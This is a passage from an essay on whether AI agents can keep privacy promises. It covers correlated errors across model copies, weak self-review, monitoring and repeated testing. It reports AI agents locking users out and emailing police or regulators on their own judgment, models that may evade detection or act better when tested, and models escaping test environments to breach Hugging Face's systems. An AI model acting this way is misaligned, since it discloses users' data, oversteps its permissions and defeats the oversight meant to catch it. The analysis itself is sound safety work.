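The fourth of the five conditions is that whoever decides whether to break a rule bears the loss from breaking it. A model fails this condition more completely than an employee does. If an AI agent breaks a rule, the loss falls on the company. The agent has no customers or salary to lose, and its conduct comes from its training and instructions.

A developer could train a model to avoid embarrassing the company. Fear of bad publicity would be the company's reason for the training, but the training itself would keep the model honest. Penalizing the model whenever it gets caught might also teach it to evade detection.

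Reputation can still work indirectly, by giving the company a reason to control its agents. Suppose agents do a million jobs a month, one job in 100,000 exposes somebody's data, and a safeguard that costs $1 million a month would prevent five of the ten resulting incidents. If each incident has a 10% chance of becoming public and would then cost the company $3 million, the safeguard saves an average of $1.5 million a month, which is more than it costs. If the chance is only 5%, it saves $750,000, and concern for reputation no longer justifies it. A company that doesn't intend to cheat may therefore still do too little to prevent mistakes that outsiders are unlikely to discover.

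Models have one clear advantage over people because they lack the personal motives behind some misuse of data. Unlike the people who reportedly misused Uber's records, a model has no former partners to track. It also has no debts to pay by selling a celebrity's address. The gain, G, from this kind of misuse is therefore close to zero, unless a person with a motive is instructing the model.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

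The differences among a company's employees are a form of protection. If 1,000 employees received a misleading instruction and each had a 1% chance of acting on it, about ten would do so, and many of the others might object. A thousand copies of one model could react much more alike. In the extreme case, there would be a 1% chance that all of them acted on the instruction and a 99% chance that none did. The average would still be ten, but when the instruction did work, it would work on all 1,000 copies instead of about ten employees.

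Review is also weaker when the reviewer is similar to the agent it checks. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous change in 1% of its tasks. A reviewer who misses a tenth of these changes would let through one per 1,000 tasks. A copy of the agent might overlook the same problems the agent does, and if it missed nine-tenths of the changes, it would let through nine per 1,000 tasks.

Using a different company's model as the reviewer should help, but probably less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially similar, even when they came from different companies.

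When every copy of a model has the same fault, the fault appears in thousands of jobs, so it is more likely to be noticed than one employee's secret habit. A developer who corrects it can also replace every copy at once.

### Would a model report its own company?

As described earlier, one deterrent to secret logging is that a company needs engineers to build the system, and any of them might reveal it. If models write the code, fewer people need to know. Whether this makes secrecy easier depends partly on whether a model would refuse to help or would tell someone.

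Some models have reported apparent wrongdoing in tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes scenarios in which the model had access to a company's tools, was instructed to act boldly and found evidence of serious misconduct. It often acted boldly, sometimes by locking users out of systems or emailing the press and the police. In one scenario it found signs of falsified clinical trial data and wrote to US regulators.

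Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this more broadly in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, using staged cases of misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Agents reported misconduct more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when their tasks were complicated or when they had clear alternative courses of action.

A company planning something improper could therefore reduce the risk of exposure by choosing a different model or rewording its instructions. It could also divide the work into pieces that look harmless, as it might with human engineers. The possibility of a report may add a little to ε, but users shouldn't rely on it.

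An AI agent that emails the police about its user has disclosed that user's data, and it may have misunderstood what it read. A novelist's notes about a poisoning or an accountant's file on suspected fraud could easily look like evidence of a crime. An agent could break a privacy promise this way with apparently good motives and without any benefit to its provider.

### What a developer can do with a model

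The strongest argument for trusting models with this work is that a developer can examine and change them in ways no employer could with a person. The developer can put a model in the same tempting situation 10,000 times, record everything it does, and retrain it if it fails. An employee would notice when the situation was repeated and could reasonably object to being treated this way.

OpenAI did much of this after its model posted the benchmark results. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company stopped access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, retrained the model and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before allowing limited use again. OpenAI found that the model had become worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and says that training it to remember them made it follow them for longer. The new monitor checks the whole sequence of the model's actions instead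 of each action separately, and can pause the work and alert the user.

Even if a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time under those conditions, which would allow up to 3,000 failures in ten million jobs. Real work also differs from tests, and a model that can tell the two apart may behave better during tests, just as a dishonest provider may when it recognizes an audit.

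Logs help only if somebody acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's report on how its models escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, weeks before the breach. OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. This was a failure by people and procedures, and fear of public embarrassment should give OpenAI a strong reason to correct it.

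A complete log of an agent's work creates its own privacy problem because it includes whatever the agent read. A provider that keeps such logs builds up another store of users' data, which its staff can misuse and a court can demand. The provider could instead log which files an agent opened without copying their contents. That would be enough to show that an agent had looked at Alice's chats without a reason, but often not whether it had passed on what it read.
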